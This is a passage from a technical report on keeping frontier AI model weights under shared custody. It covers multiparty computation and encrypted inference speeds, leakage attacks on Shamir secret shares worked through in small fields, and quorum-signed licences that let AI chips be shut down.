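Any operation in a network other than a sum of products causes similar trouble. Many activation functions depend on whether a number is positive. In the toy field, 1 to 8 could stand for positive numbers and 9 to 16 for negative ones, but a polynomial that tells them apart modulo 17 may need a degree as high as 16. This approach is infeasible in a field with 2⁶¹ − 1 elements. Zhang and colleagues instead have the custodians work on shares of the individual bits. The number of message rounds then grows with the base-2 logarithm of the number of bits,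 which is about six for 61 bits.

Normalisation, which keeps activations at a similar scale, divides them by a square root. Custodians can approximate 1/√a with Newton's method, which starts from a guess y and replaces it with y(3 − ay²)/2. For a = 4 and a first guess of 0.6, the next values are 0.468, 0.497 and 0.49997. Each step takes three multiplications in a row, each of which needs a degree reduction and a division.

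Softmax, which a language model uses to decide how much attention to pay to each earlier token, is worse. The custodians have to find the largest of a long list of numbers, compute an exponential for each one, add up the exponentials and divide each by the total. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) also found that on GPUs the large matrix multiplications can be made fast, so these smaller steps and the rescaling account for most of the remaining overhead.

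The steps also have to happen one after another, so in the protocol of Ben-Or and colleagues, the number of message rounds is proportional to the depth of the calculation. In *Non-cryptographic fault-tolerant computing in a constant number of rounds of interaction*, Bar-Ilan and Beaver (1989) called this unacceptable in practice and found a way to evaluate any finite function in a constant expected number of rounds. Systems for neural networks still mostly go through the model layer by layer.

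### Measured speeds

The first well-known result for a modern language model came in 2023, when Dong and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B, which has seven billion weights, on a system called PUMA. Producing one token took about five minutes. PUMA splits each number among three servers so that any two can reconstruct it, just as the three trustees do when they hand copies to their neighbours. With a threshold of two, multiplying shared numbers requires 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 servers, so three are just enough.

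Sigma, published by Gupta and colleagues in 2024, uses two servers with GPUs. It took roughly 40 seconds to process a prompt of 128 tokens and generate the next token with the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2. That model still appears to be among the largest language models run this way in published work. With a threshold of two, perfect secrecy would require a third server, so Sigma relies on computational assumptions and on keys prepared in advance.

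Those keys come from function secret sharing, which splits a function rather than a number. A function such as "is this number below 100?" becomes two keys, one for each server. The servers reveal the number only after adding a random mask to it. Each server then applies its key to the masked number and gets a share of the answer, without sending another message. FuseFSS builds these keys automatically for many different functions. Ma and colleagues found that it ran BERT and GPT-style models at 1.24 to 1.50 times Sigma's speed, with 9 to 16 per cent less communication. Its keys are also 20 to 24 per cent smaller, which matters because the servers need fresh keys for every calculation.

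Ma and colleagues designed FuseFSS mainly to hide users' prompts, and they treat the model as public unless stated otherwise. Their method also works when the weights are shared, but the two cases differ in which multiplications need an exchange to reduce the degree. With public weights, multiplying activations by a weight matrix doesn't need one, but multiplying two activations, as in attention, still does.

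The system built by Zhang and colleagues is closer to the k-of-n schemes that a custody arrangement would use. Most earlier systems supported at most four parties, but this one supports many more. It also packs several numbers into one polynomial, as a ramp scheme does. Compared with a 2024 system that also used Shamir's scheme, it cut total communication by a factor of up to 6.8 and total running time by a factor of up to 1.8, and the advantage grew with the number of parties. However, it was tested on image networks such as VGG16, which are far smaller than language models.

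Packing also requires more custodians. A polynomial that carries two numbers and hides both from any two custodians has degree 3, so multiplication needs seven custodians instead of five. Adding two custodians to a 3-of-5 scheme can therefore either speed up the computation or let it tolerate absences, but not both.

In *Federated Inference*, Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026) propose the arrangement nearest to shared custody. Several organisations each own a model and distribute shares of its weights among a group of computing parties. Users' inputs and all intermediate results also stay split into shares, and only the final answer becomes readable. The design combines the answers of independently trained models, whereas custodians of a frontier model would hold shares of a single one, but the cryptographic task is the same. The design assumes that no group of colluding parties can see everything,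 and whether that holds again depends on who the parties are.

Zhu and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the server can read its own model but not the client's document. They combine MPC with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers. A 12-layer model on one A100 GPU took 77.3 minutes to process 2,048 tokens, or about 2.3 seconds per token. With four GPUs it took 36 minutes.

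| Measured by | Model | Who can read the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues (PUMA) | LLaMA-7B | No single server | About 5 minutes for one token |
| Gupta and colleagues (Sigma) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | No single server | About 40 seconds for a 128-token prompt and one new token |
| Zhang and colleagues | Image networks | No group below the privacy limit | Up to 1.8 times as fast as a 2024 system |
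| Ma and colleagues | BERT and GPT-style models | Everyone, by default | 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as Sigma |
| Zhu and colleagues | 12-layer Mamba-2 | The server | 77.3 minutes for 2,048 tokens |

### What a frontier model would need

No one has published an MPC run with a trillion weights, so any figure for a frontier model is an extrapolation. Memory is the easiest part to estimate. aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026) puts the total memory of a machine with eight B300 GPUs at 2.3 terabytes. The ordinary one-terabyte model fits on one machine, but under MPC each custodian needs four machines to hold an eight-terabyte share. Five custodians therefore need 20 machines, or 160 GPUs in total.

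The delay depends mostly on how far apart the machines are. Suppose the model has 60 layers and each layer needs 100 sequential exchanges of messages, or 6,000 exchanges per token. Finding the largest of 1,000 numbers accounts for 60 of the 100, because it takes ten successive comparisons of six rounds each. Between cities, at 20 milliseconds per exchange, each token would take two minutes. Model splitting added a tenth of a second per token over the same distance. Within one building, at a tenth of a millisecond per exchange, each token would take 0.6 seconds. Function secret sharing would reduce the number of exchanges considerably but would give up perfect secrecy.

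The volume of data adds to this. If Sigma's time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a trillion weights would take 77 times as long as 13 billion, or about 50 minutes for a short prompt and one token. That is probably too pessimistic, since later tokens need less work than the prompt and the custodians would use far more GPUs than Sigma did. Faster networks would also help. Each new token might therefore plausibly take anywhere from about a second, with excellent engineering and all the machines side by side, to many minutes.

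Mixture-of-experts models would lose most of their efficiency if the choice of experts had to stay hidden. That choice depends on the text, so custodians who could see it would learn something about the user's conversation. The simplest way to hide it is to run every expert and discard most of the results. For Kimi K3, that means running 896 experts per layer instead of 16, or 56 times the work. The custodians could instead accept the leak, because the choice reveals little about the weights themselves.

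For comparison, aistack served Kimi K3 without encryption on a single machine with eight B300s. Sixteen simultaneous users received 122 tokens a second in total, so each waited about 0.13 seconds per token. Even the most favourable estimate for MPC is several times slower and requires 20 times the hardware. Confidential computing usually reduces throughput by 1 to 40 per cent, so a company that trusts the chips has little reason to choose MPC for a public service.

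Long delays matter less for rare, important jobs. Suppose a regulator wants to test a withdrawn model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Each answer takes one new token, and the custodians can process many questions at once because they can send the messages for different questions together. At ten minutes a token, the test might finish within days, and no one would have to assemble the model.

### Encrypted prompts and readable weights

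The fastest public demonstration of computing on hidden data in late 2026 uses fully homomorphic encryption rather than MPC. The Belgian company Belfort released the system, Bel-0, on 30 November, and it runs Llama 3.1 8B. The user's device encrypts the prompt, the server computes on the encrypted numbers, and only the holder of the secret key can read the answer. De Poorter (2026) announced in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that it produces about two tokens a second on eight B200 GPUs. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives a more exact figure of 1.7.

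That is about 20 times faster than the best academic prototype and about 70 times slower than the same model without encryption, according to Faisal (2026), in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts*. The encrypted arithmetic is approximate, but this hardly affects the answers. In a test of 304,061 tokens, Bel-0's output differed from the ordinary model's on about 85 tokens (0.028 per cent).

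Bel-0 protects the user from the server but does not protect the model, which uses Meta's original weights that anyone can download. In the preview, a prompt and its answer can total at most 513 tokens, the service handles one request at a time, and all users share one secret key. Belfort recommends the preview for test data only.

Custodians could adapt the idea by encrypting the weights as well and splitting the secret key among themselves. A single operator would then do all the computing without exchanging messages with the others, and a quorum would decrypt only the answers. The 2k − 1 limit would no longer apply, so a 5-of-7 scheme would work. The secrecy would be computational, though, and multiplying two encrypted numbers takes longer than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one.

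The operator could also send the custodians a piece of the encrypted weights and claim that it was an answer. The custodians would decrypt it, and after enough requests the operator would have the model. To prevent this, they would need proof that each item came from running the model on a prompt. Belfort acknowledges that Bel-0 offers no such proof, since its server could run a different model without the user knowing.

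### What perfect MPC leaves open

MPC protects the weights only if different people control the machines. As in storage, a company that hosts the servers of three out of five custodians has a quorum. The risk is greater with MPC because speed favors keeping the machines together. A custodian can keep a smartcard in another country, but MPC runs some 200 times faster when all the machines are in one building, and the building's owner then has physical access to a quorum. Separate locked rooms and guards would help, as would confidential computing on each machine, which would force an attacker to break into several chips instead of one. Machines that compute all day can also leak parts of their shares through power use or timing, and the proofs do not cover this leakage.

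The protocol hides prompts and answers from the custodians as thoroughly as it hides the weights. The custodians can count tokens and stop the service, but a regulator who wanted to refuse dangerous requests would have to run a filter inside the protocol, and everyone would have to agree on that filter beforehand. A version that showed prompts to the custodians would be simpler but less private, and it would alarm many users.

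MPC hides everything except the output, and the output reveals how the model behaves. A competitor can collect many answers and train its own model to give similar ones, which is called distillation. The copy has different weights and may be weaker, but the competitor never needs a share. The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale".

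No choice of k and n affects this. The custodians could limit how many answers each customer receives, as companies already do, but customers can open accounts under many names. A slow service happens to give some protection. At two minutes per token, one conversation yields 720 tokens a day, whereas a single machine running at the speed aistack measured for Kimi K3 produces a billion tokens in 95 days.

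## When every share leaks a little

The proof that k − 1 complete shares reveal nothing does not cover an attacker who learns a few bits of every share. A machine that computes with a share can leak such bits, because its running time and power use depend slightly on the numbers it handles. Cryptographers call this local leakage, because each leaked value depends on only one share.

In a 3-of-5 scheme for three-bit secrets, one well-chosen bit from each of three shares can reveal one bit of the secret with certainty, even though two complete shares, which contain six bits, reveal nothing about it.

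### A trace attack in a field of eight elements

The attack works in fields of size 2^m, which are the natural choice for bytes. GF(8) is small enough to work through by hand. Its elements are the three-bit numbers from 0 to 7. Addition is XOR, which writes a 1 wherever the bits differ, so 5 + 3 is 101 XOR 011 = 110, or 6. Multiplying by 2 shifts the bits one place to the left and, if this produces a fourth bit, XORs the result with 1011. So 2 × 3 is 110, or 6, and 2 × 4 is 1000 XOR 1011 = 0011, or 3.

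In this field, the polynomial 5 + 4x + 2x² gives custodians 1 to 5 the shares 3, 5, 3, 4 and 2. Lagrange's formula gives custodians 1, 2 and 4 the multipliers 2, 4 and 7, and they recover the constant term as 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 + 7 × 4 = 6 + 2 + 1 = 5.

The trace function turns each field element into a single bit. In GF(8) it is Tr(x) = x + x² + x⁴, and larger fields continue the pattern up to m terms. Squaring a sum in these fields gives the sum of the squares, because the cross terms ab + ab cancel. It follows that Tr(a + b) = Tr(a) + Tr(b), and so

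Tr(s) = Tr(2 f(1)) + Tr(4 f(2)) + Tr(7 f(4))

Each term on the right is one bit that depends on one share. In this version of GF(8), the trace is the last bit.

| Custodian | Share | Share × multiplier | Trace | How to read it from the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 011 | 110 | 0 | First bit |
| 2 | 101 | 010 | 0 | Middle bit |
| 4 | 100 | 001 | 1 | XOR of all three bits |

The traces add up to 1, the last bit of the secret, 101. The same method works for any threshold, using one bit from each of k shares.

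Custodians 1, 2 and 3 are an even easier target. Their multipliers are all 1, here and in GF(256) with the usual numbering, so the secret is the XOR of their shares. XORing the last bits of the three shares therefore gives the last bit of the secret. Maji, Nguyen and colleagues warn in *Security of Shamir's Secret-sharing against Physical Bit Leakage* that carelessly chosen evaluation points expose Shamir's scheme to this kind of attack.

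The attacker may not need a particular bit, only the number of 1s in each share, which power measurements can reveal. *Resilience of Inner-Product Masking Scheme Against Hamming Weight Leakage* points out that when a secret is the XOR of its shares, adding these counts shows whether the secret has an even or odd number of 1s. In the example, 011, 101 and 011 contain six 1s in total, so the secret has an even number.

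Losing one bit of a 256-bit wrapping key halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, which still leaves 2²⁵⁵. To reduce the search to 2⁸⁰ keys, the attacker would need 176 bits from each of three shares. For a terabyte file shared byte by byte, learning one bit of every byte would take a large leak of 125 gigabytes from each of three custodians.

### When one bit per share gives the whole secret

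In 2016 Venkatesan Guruswami and Mary Wootters showed that one bit from each of the other symbols in a Reed–Solomon codeword can sometimes recover a missing symbol. They wanted to help storage systems replace a failed disk without reading k whole symbols from the others, where k is the code's dimension. For a code of length N over GF(2^m), this works if N − k ≥ 2^(m−1). *Optimal Repair Schemes for Some Families of Full-Length Reed-Solomon Codes* (2017) generalizes this condition to allow more than one bit from each position.

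In Shamir's scheme the secret is the missing symbol, so N = n + 1. With GF(8), seven custodians meet the condition for any threshold up to four. Extending the example to seven custodians, each one leaks the last bit of their share divided by their number:

| Custodian | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Share ÷ number | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
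| Leaked bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bits from custodians 4, 5, 6 and 7 add up to 1, the first bit of the secret. Those from 2, 3, 6 and 7 add up to 0, the middle bit, and those from 1, 3, 5 and 7 add up to 1, the last bit. Together, the seven bits reveal the whole secret, 101, although no custodian gave away a complete share. Seven bits are enough because those from custodians 3, 5, 6 and 7 are each used in more than one sum.

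With bytes, the condition becomes n ≥ k + 127, so a threshold of three would need at least 130 custodians. Five or seven custodians leaking one bit each can't reveal a whole secret byte, because seven bits have only 128 combinations and a byte has 256 possible values. These small schemes still lose at least one bit per byte to the trace attack. In a 3-of-5 scheme, an attacker with one bit from each custodian can get two bits by choosing custodian 3's bit so that it works with both custodians 1 and 2 and custodians 4 and 5.

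Having many custodians does not always make the method attractive to a thief either. *Trace Repair Never Loses to Classical Repair* (Kim, Kruglik and Kiah, 2025) states that the original scheme transfers less data than reading k whole symbols only if k > (N − 1)/m. For a code that uses all 256 points of the byte field, k must be at least 32. With a threshold of three, a thief would need 255 separate bits under the original scheme, compared with 24 bits for reading three whole bytes.

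### Why prime fields leak less

The trace attack depends on dividing the field in a way that is consistent with addition. In GF(8), half the elements end in 0 and half in 1, and the last bits of two elements always determine the last bit of their sum. Arithmetic modulo a prime has no such division because sums wrap around.

In the earlier example modulo 17, custodians 1, 2 and 4 multiply their shares by 14, 15 and 6 to get 1, 9 and 12. These add up to 22, which wraps round once to give the secret, 5. The last bits of the three products are 1, 1 and 0, so their total is even, but wrapping round subtracts 17 and makes the secret odd. An attacker who sees only the last bits does not know whether the total wrapped round zero, one or two times.

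The attacker can still make a good guess because the total usually wraps exactly once. This happens in 216 of the 289 equally likely cases if the secret is 8, and in 213 if it is 9. An attacker who knows the secret is 8 or 9 can therefore use the three last bits to guess correctly about 74 per cent of the time. Rescaling the shares first makes the method work for any other pair of secrets. With a threshold of five and a large prime, it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time, and the threshold has to reach about 33 before the attacker's advantage drops below one in a million.

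Benhamouda, Degwekar and colleagues (2019) proved a theorem about this fading advantage in *On the Local Leakage Resilience of Linear Secret Sharing Schemes*, the full version of a 2018 conference paper. In their model, the attacker chooses in advance any function for each share, as long as its output has at most m bits. The scheme is resilient if the outputs have almost the same joint distribution whichever secret the dealer shared.

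The proof again uses coding theory. An attacker can exploit any set of multipliers that makes a weighted sum of the shares depend only on the secret. These sets form the dual code, which is also MDS, so each nonzero one involves at least k shares. In a field of prime size p, every share involved weakens the attacker's signal. But there are about p^(n−k+1) such sets, so the proof works only if k is large enough for the weakening to outweigh the number of sets.

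The 2018 work proved resilience to one leaked bit per share for thresholds of at least 0.907n. Later papers reduced this to 0.85n in 2021, 0.78n in 2022, 0.69n in 2023 and 0.668n in 2025. In October 2026, *Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing* (Nguyen, 2026) brought the fraction of n below one half, by 10⁻¹⁴. *Improved Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing* (Sun and Wootters, 2026) independently did the same. Both proofs use new limits on how many codewords can match short lists of symbols in many positions. A month later, *An Explicit Below Half Threshold Bound for the Local Leakage Resilience* (Zhang, Wang and Kong, 2026) reached 0.489n.

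Benhamouda and colleagues conjectured that any fixed fraction of n is enough. Zhang and colleagues report that Hwang and colleagues have proved this for almost all choices of evaluation points, with restrictions on field size. Whether the conjecture holds for every choice remains open below 0.489n.

The theorems hold only when n is sufficiently large, so they do not cover 3-of-5 or 5-of-7 schemes, even though the thresholds of 0.6n and 0.71n seem high enough. Nguyen also proved that a scheme with k ≥ (1/2 + δ)n withstands (δ/24) log₂ n leaked bits per share, rounded down. With a threshold of three quarters of n, it takes 2⁹⁶ custodians for this formula to give one bit per share.

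Partial leaks are more damaging when the attacker also holds complete shares. An attacker with two complete shares of a 3-of-5 scheme in effect faces a 1-of-3 scheme, in which every further leaked bit reveals information about the secret.

### Attacks in any field

Some attacks work in prime fields too, even with few custodians. Nielsen and Simkin, in *Lower Bounds for Leakage-Resilient Secret Sharing*, describe one on 2-of-n schemes that needs only one bit per share to test whether the secret is some number s₀. For each custodian, the leakage function draws the straight line through s₀ at zero and that custodian's share. It then finds the line's height at custodian 1's point and looks up a bit for that height in the same random table. If the guess is right, every line is the one the dealer used, so all the bits agree. If it is wrong, the heights all differ, and with five custodians the bits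 agree by chance only one time in 16.

The attack also works on a 3-of-5 scheme if the attacker sees one complete share before choosing the functions. But it only tests guesses, so it is of little use against a random 256-bit key.

Nielsen and Simkin also proved that one bit per share can be enough to find the whole secret when the threshold is below roughly n/log n. Their attacker checks every possible sharing against the leaked bits, which takes far too long in practice. Hoffmann and Simkin showed that such attacks can succeed even if random noise replaces a constant fraction of the leaked bits.

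A newer attack needs slightly more leakage but very little computation. *Scale, Round, Break* (Boudgoust and Simkin, 2026) describes an attack that uses about log₂ k bits per share, plus a constant, against any scheme that recovers the secret as a weighted sum. Suppose each of three custodians leaks their weighted share rounded to the nearest eighth of the field, which takes three bits. If the weighted shares are 1, 9 and 12 modulo 17, the leaked values are 0, 4 and 6 eighths. These add up to 10 eighths, which wraps round to 2 eighths. Two eighths of 17 is 4.25, close to the true secret of 5. The three rounding errors total at most three sixteenths of the field, so the attacker can always distinguish two secrets that lie half the field apart. Scaling the shares before rounding can separate secrets that are closer together. A larger prime does not prevent the attack, because the number of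 bits needed depends on k, not the field's size.

All of these attacks assume that the attacker can obtain the chosen bits. They are proofs of what those bits would reveal and have not been demonstrated on real machines, and nobody appears to have published such an attack on shared model weights. A power meter also doesn't usually measure the exact function an attacker would choose. Nguyen proved that when the threshold is any fixed fraction of n, Shamir's scheme in a prime field resists almost all leakage functions, again for large n.

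### Choosing a field for the weights

For a small group of custodians, the most useful positive result is about leaks of physical bits from stored shares. Maji, Nguyen and colleagues proved in *Leakage-resilience of the Shamir Secret-sharing Scheme against Physical-bit Leakages* that if the prime is large enough and the dealer chooses the evaluation points at random, Shamir's scheme resists these leaks with high probability at every threshold from two upwards. The proof doesn't cover reconstruction, when a machine may multiply a share by its Lagrange multiplier and leak a bit of the product.

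Prime-field arithmetic is practical even for a terabyte file. The prime 2⁶¹ − 1 is convenient, and some MPC systems already use it. If each number carries seven bytes of the file and takes up eight bytes on disk, a share grows from 1 to 1.14 terabytes. Splitting the file among five custodians with a threshold of three takes ten multiplications for each of 143 billion numbers. At an assumed billion multiplications a second, one processor core would finish in about 24 minutes. Collecting the two terabytes of random numbers would take far longer. For a wrapping key, the extra storage and computation are negligible, so a designer worried about leakage has little reason to keep doing the arithmetic on bytes.

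Repeated use is the greater difficulty. A share on an unplugged disk gives an attacker nothing to measure, and a smartcard handles its share only during occasional ceremonies. Under MPC, the machines use the same shares of the weights for every token, so an attacker can repeat a measurement to average out the noise, then move to the next bit. Theorems that allow one bit of leakage per share don't cover months of such measurements. Refreshing the shares prevents an attacker from combining leaks from different periods, but bits of the weights that have already leaked stay known. Because MPC needs eight-terabyte shares, each refresh among five custodians would also require sending 160 terabytes.

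### Longer shares that tolerate leaks

Researchers have also designed schemes to withstand leakage. Nielsen and Simkin give a computationally secure 2-of-n scheme for a one-bit secret. Each custodian stores a long random string and a short one. The dealer masks each custodian's real share with bits computed from that custodian's long string and another custodian's short string. Two custodians who meet can remove the masks. Someone who spies on each custodian separately doesn't know the right short string when choosing what to leak, so they would have to take almost all of the long one. The long string has to be slightly longer than the leak the scheme is meant to tolerate.

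Nielsen and Simkin also proved a lower limit on share length for schemes with information-theoretic security. If t shares determine all the others, each share must be at least ℓ(n − k)/t bits long to tolerate a leak of ℓ bits per share. In ordinary Shamir sharing, t equals k, so a 2-of-100 scheme needs shares at least 49 times as long as the leak. For a 3-of-5 scheme, the limit is only two thirds of the leak.

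According to Nguyen, general methods can now add leakage resistance to schemes with other thresholds, but the resulting schemes may no longer be linear. Without linearity, custodians could not add shares or multiply them by public numbers unless they first removed the protection, so such schemes are poorly suited to running a model under MPC.

Leakage-resilient schemes suit a wrapping key much better than the weights themselves. An ordinary share of the key is 32 bytes, too small for any limit on outgoing data to stop. Stefan Dziembowski and Krzysztof Pietrzak proposed making shares artificially long so that a thief would struggle to steal a whole one. If each share took up 100 gigabytes and a custodian's network let out at most 10 gigabytes, the limit would protect both the key and the weights. Once a quorum reconstructs the key, however, it is 32 bytes long again, so the limit no longer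 protects it.

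## Chip licences signed by a quorum

Unlike custodians of a wrapping key, custodians of a signing key never have to reconstruct it, because k of them can sign without combining their shares. Shared custody is therefore better suited to switching AI chips off than to keeping a running model secret.

### Three kinds of shutdown key

A "shutdown key" can be a key that signs a stop order, a key that signs permission to continue, or a decryption key that the custodians destroy so that nobody can load the model again.

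| Kind of key | Who can force a shutdown | Who can prevent one | Effect of losing the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a stop order | k custodians, by signing | n − k + 1, by refusing | Nobody can stop the machines |
| Signs permission to continue | n − k + 1, by refusing | k, by signing | The machines stop |
| Decrypts the weights | n − k + 1, by destroying their shares | k, by keeping theirs | Nobody can load the model again |

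In a 3-of-5 scheme, each of these groups has three members, so the choice of key doesn't seem to matter. In a 5-of-7 scheme, a stop order needs five custodians, and three can block it. If the machines instead need permission to run, five custodians must sign to keep them running, and three can stop them.

In *Part III* of a series on AI chips and international security, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest licences that are valid with a signature from any one of several major states. This is a 1-of-n scheme, so a chip would stop only if all of those states refused to sign. It protects users from a hostile government, but it also lets a single state keep a dangerous model running.

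The decryption key is the slowest of the three. Destroying its shares does not affect a copy already in GPU memory, and the custodians cannot undo the destruction, whereas they can reverse a licence refusal.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, mention hardware that could shut down large clusters remotely. But a stop order has to reach the chips, and an operator who wants to keep them running can unplug the network cable. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that no signal can reliably reach chips that are offline, physically shielded and in an unknown place. Chips that need a licence to keep running avoid this problem, because disconnecting them also stops them from receiving new licences.

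### A chip that stops without a licence

Researchers call this approach offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) treats it as a future option in case AI's risks come to justify it. The paper lists tampering and privacy among the unsolved problems.

The quickest version would be an update to the firmware (built-in software) of existing chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes licences that each specify one chip, carry a serial number and allow a set number of clock cycles. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which last about a week at 1.7 gigahertz. The chip records the serial number so its owner cannot reuse the licence. Such an update might be ready within a year, but someone with physical access to the chip could attack the one place where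 it checks licences.

The 2025 design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, all over the chip. Each block works separately:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero. The block controls a small but essential piece of circuitry, such as a switch that sends data left or right, and keeps it off.
2. The block generates a 128-bit random number, called a nonce. The chip's owner sends it to whoever issues the licences.
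3. The issuer signs the nonce and returns the signature, which is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Every operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the essential circuit stops until the next licence arrives.

An old licence is useless because it matches an old nonce. The main design also stores no secret on the chip, so an attacker who takes the chip apart finds only a public key.

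The blocks are small. The largest part of each is a circuit that checks signatures made with ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve scheme. A compact version of this circuit has about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100.

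A thief would have to disable most of the blocks to use a stolen chip, without damaging the circuits next to them. The most common tools for editing chips use beams of gallium ions and are too coarse for the newest chips. This is a plausible defence against a covert project to unlock 10,000 chips or more. But the proposal has no prototype, and a fault in the blocks could stop legitimate work. Buyers and foreign governments would also have to trust the factory or inspect a sample of its chips.

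A thief who gets the signing key can ignore the blocks and license every chip that accepts it. Because the public key is part of the wiring, the owners cannot change it in chips they have already sold. Petrie's first defence is a quorum of independent parties who must cooperate to use the key. The paper also recommends hardware security modules and different keys for different batches of chips. Losing the key would be just as serious because all the chips would stop for good, so splitting it without spare shares would be reckless.

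The custodians can still refresh their shares without changing the public key. A related procedure gives shares of the same key to new custodians, so a regulator could replace an auditor without changing the chips.

### Signing without assembling the key

Each custodian could sign the licence with their own key. *Part II* of the same series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a design in which the device stores the custodians' public keys and accepts an update once it counts k valid signatures from different custodians. This is easy to understand, and the signatures show who agreed. It suits a small security block less well, because the block would have to store all n public keys and check k signatures every time.

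With a threshold signature, the custodians hold Shamir shares of one signing key and jointly produce one ordinary signature. The chip can verify it with one public key, without storing k or n.

Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify one way to do this. It builds on Schnorr signatures, which are easiest to follow with a single signer. Suppose the signing key is 5, so the public key is 64⁵ = 93 modulo 103, as in the earlier examples. The signer draws a random number, say 4, and computes 64⁴ = 61. Hashing this result with the public key and the message gives a number called the challenge. If the challenge is 3, the signer computes

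4 + 3 × 5 = 19, which is 2 modulo 17.

The signature is the pair (61, 2). To check it, the chip computes 64² and 61 × 93³ modulo 103 and gets 79 for both. They match because each equals 64 raised to the power 4 + 3 × 5.

The signer only multiplies the key by a public number and adds a random one, and custodians can do both on their shares. Suppose custodians 1, 2 and 4 sign. They draw the random numbers 6, 2 and 13, which add up to 21, or 4 modulo 17. Each publishes 64 raised to the power of their number, and the product of these values is 61. All three can then calculate the challenge, 3. Each custodian multiplies it by their share and their multiplier from Lagrange's formula, then adds their random number:

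| Custodian | Share | Multiplier | Random number | Signature share, modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 14 | 6 | 6 + 3 × 14 × 11 = 468, or 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 15 | 2 | 2 + 3 × 15 × 4 = 182, or 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 13 | 13 + 3 × 6 × 2 = 49, or 15 |

The signature shares add up to 36, which is 2 modulo 17. The custodians have therefore produced the same signature as the single signer, without anyone ever having the key, 5.

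Each random number hides a custodian's share, so the custodian must delete it after one use. If custodian 1 reused the random number 6 with a challenge of 4, the new signature share would be 10, which differs from the old one by 1. Dividing that difference by the multiplier, 14, would give the custodian's secret share, 11.

In the full protocol, each custodian uses two random numbers per signature. The custodian multiplies the second by a factor computed from the message and everything the signers have published, then adds the first. This ties each signature share to one message and one group of signers, and blocks a forgery that worked against earlier threshold versions of Schnorr.

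A coordinator collects the signature shares and adds them. The coordinator learns no secrets and cannot forge a signature even with the help of k − 1 custodians. One false signature share makes the combined signature invalid. The coordinator can identify the sender by checking each share against a public value for that custodian, then start again with a different custodian. An absent custodian also delays signing until the coordinator picks a replacement.

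Signing licences this way is far easier than running a model on shares. A share of the key is only 32 bytes long, and a signature takes two rounds of messages and a few calculations. A thief who breaks into the coordinator's machine finds only signatures. The custodians also keep control after signing a licence, because a quorum of them must sign the next one too.

Like any signing key, this one does not have perfect secrecy. Licences also control only the chips, so someone who copies the weights can run them on any chip without a security block.

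### Why ECDSA is harder

ECDSA, the scheme in Petrie's main design, is harder to split. Its signer multiplies the key by a public number, adds the hash of the message, and divides the result by the random number.

The custodians hold the random number in pieces, and dividing by the pieces separately gives the wrong answer. In the example, 6, 2 and 13 add up to 4 modulo 17, and the inverse of 4 is 13. The inverses of the three pieces are 3, 9 and 4, which add up to 16 instead of 13. Even with shares of the correct inverse, the custodians still have to multiply it by the key, which is also secret.

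This multiplication takes 2k − 1 custodians, as it does under MPC. Protocols that use oblivious transfer or homomorphic encryption avoid this requirement but need more computation and more complicated software. A chip designer who expects a quorum to sign the licences would do better to build the blocks for a Schnorr-type scheme from the start. One option is Ed25519, an existing standard whose verification procedure accepts FROST signatures.

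### Standards and quantum computers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not yet standardised any threshold signature. In January 2026 it invited researchers to submit designs. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes the aim as collecting reference material for possible later standards. NIST lists 60 preliminary proposals from three rounds, the last of which ended in October. They include FROST and at least six threshold versions of ECDSA. The original deadline for complete submissions was 19 October, but NIST put off confirming any date until after the third round. A first assessment is due around 2027.

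A large quantum computer would break both Schnorr signatures and ECDSA, and NIST plans to disallow such schemes by 2035. The doubts raised in December about 256-bit elliptic curves make this more urgent for chips, because a designer has to choose the signature scheme years before the chips reach a data centre, and the blocks cannot switch to another scheme afterwards.

The obvious replacement is ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard modelled partly on Schnorr signatures. Its signer produces a candidate signature, tests whether publishing it might reveal something about the key, and discards it if so. Getting a usable signature takes 3.85 to 5.1 attempts on average, depending on the version. A quorum has to run the test together without exposing the candidates that fail. Three teams on NIST's list, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, have proposed ways to do this.

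Signatures built only from hash functions rest on safer assumptions but are even harder to share, because the custodians would have to compute the hash function on shares. Brandão and Peralta do not expect an efficient version for general k and n, though two teams have proposed ideas. The list still includes a threshold version of HAWK, the scheme that Claude Mythos Preview weakened in July.

Petrie suggests putting blocks with different signature schemes in the same chip, so that breaking one scheme does not unlock the chip. The custodians would then need shares of several keys, and losing any one key would stop the chip.

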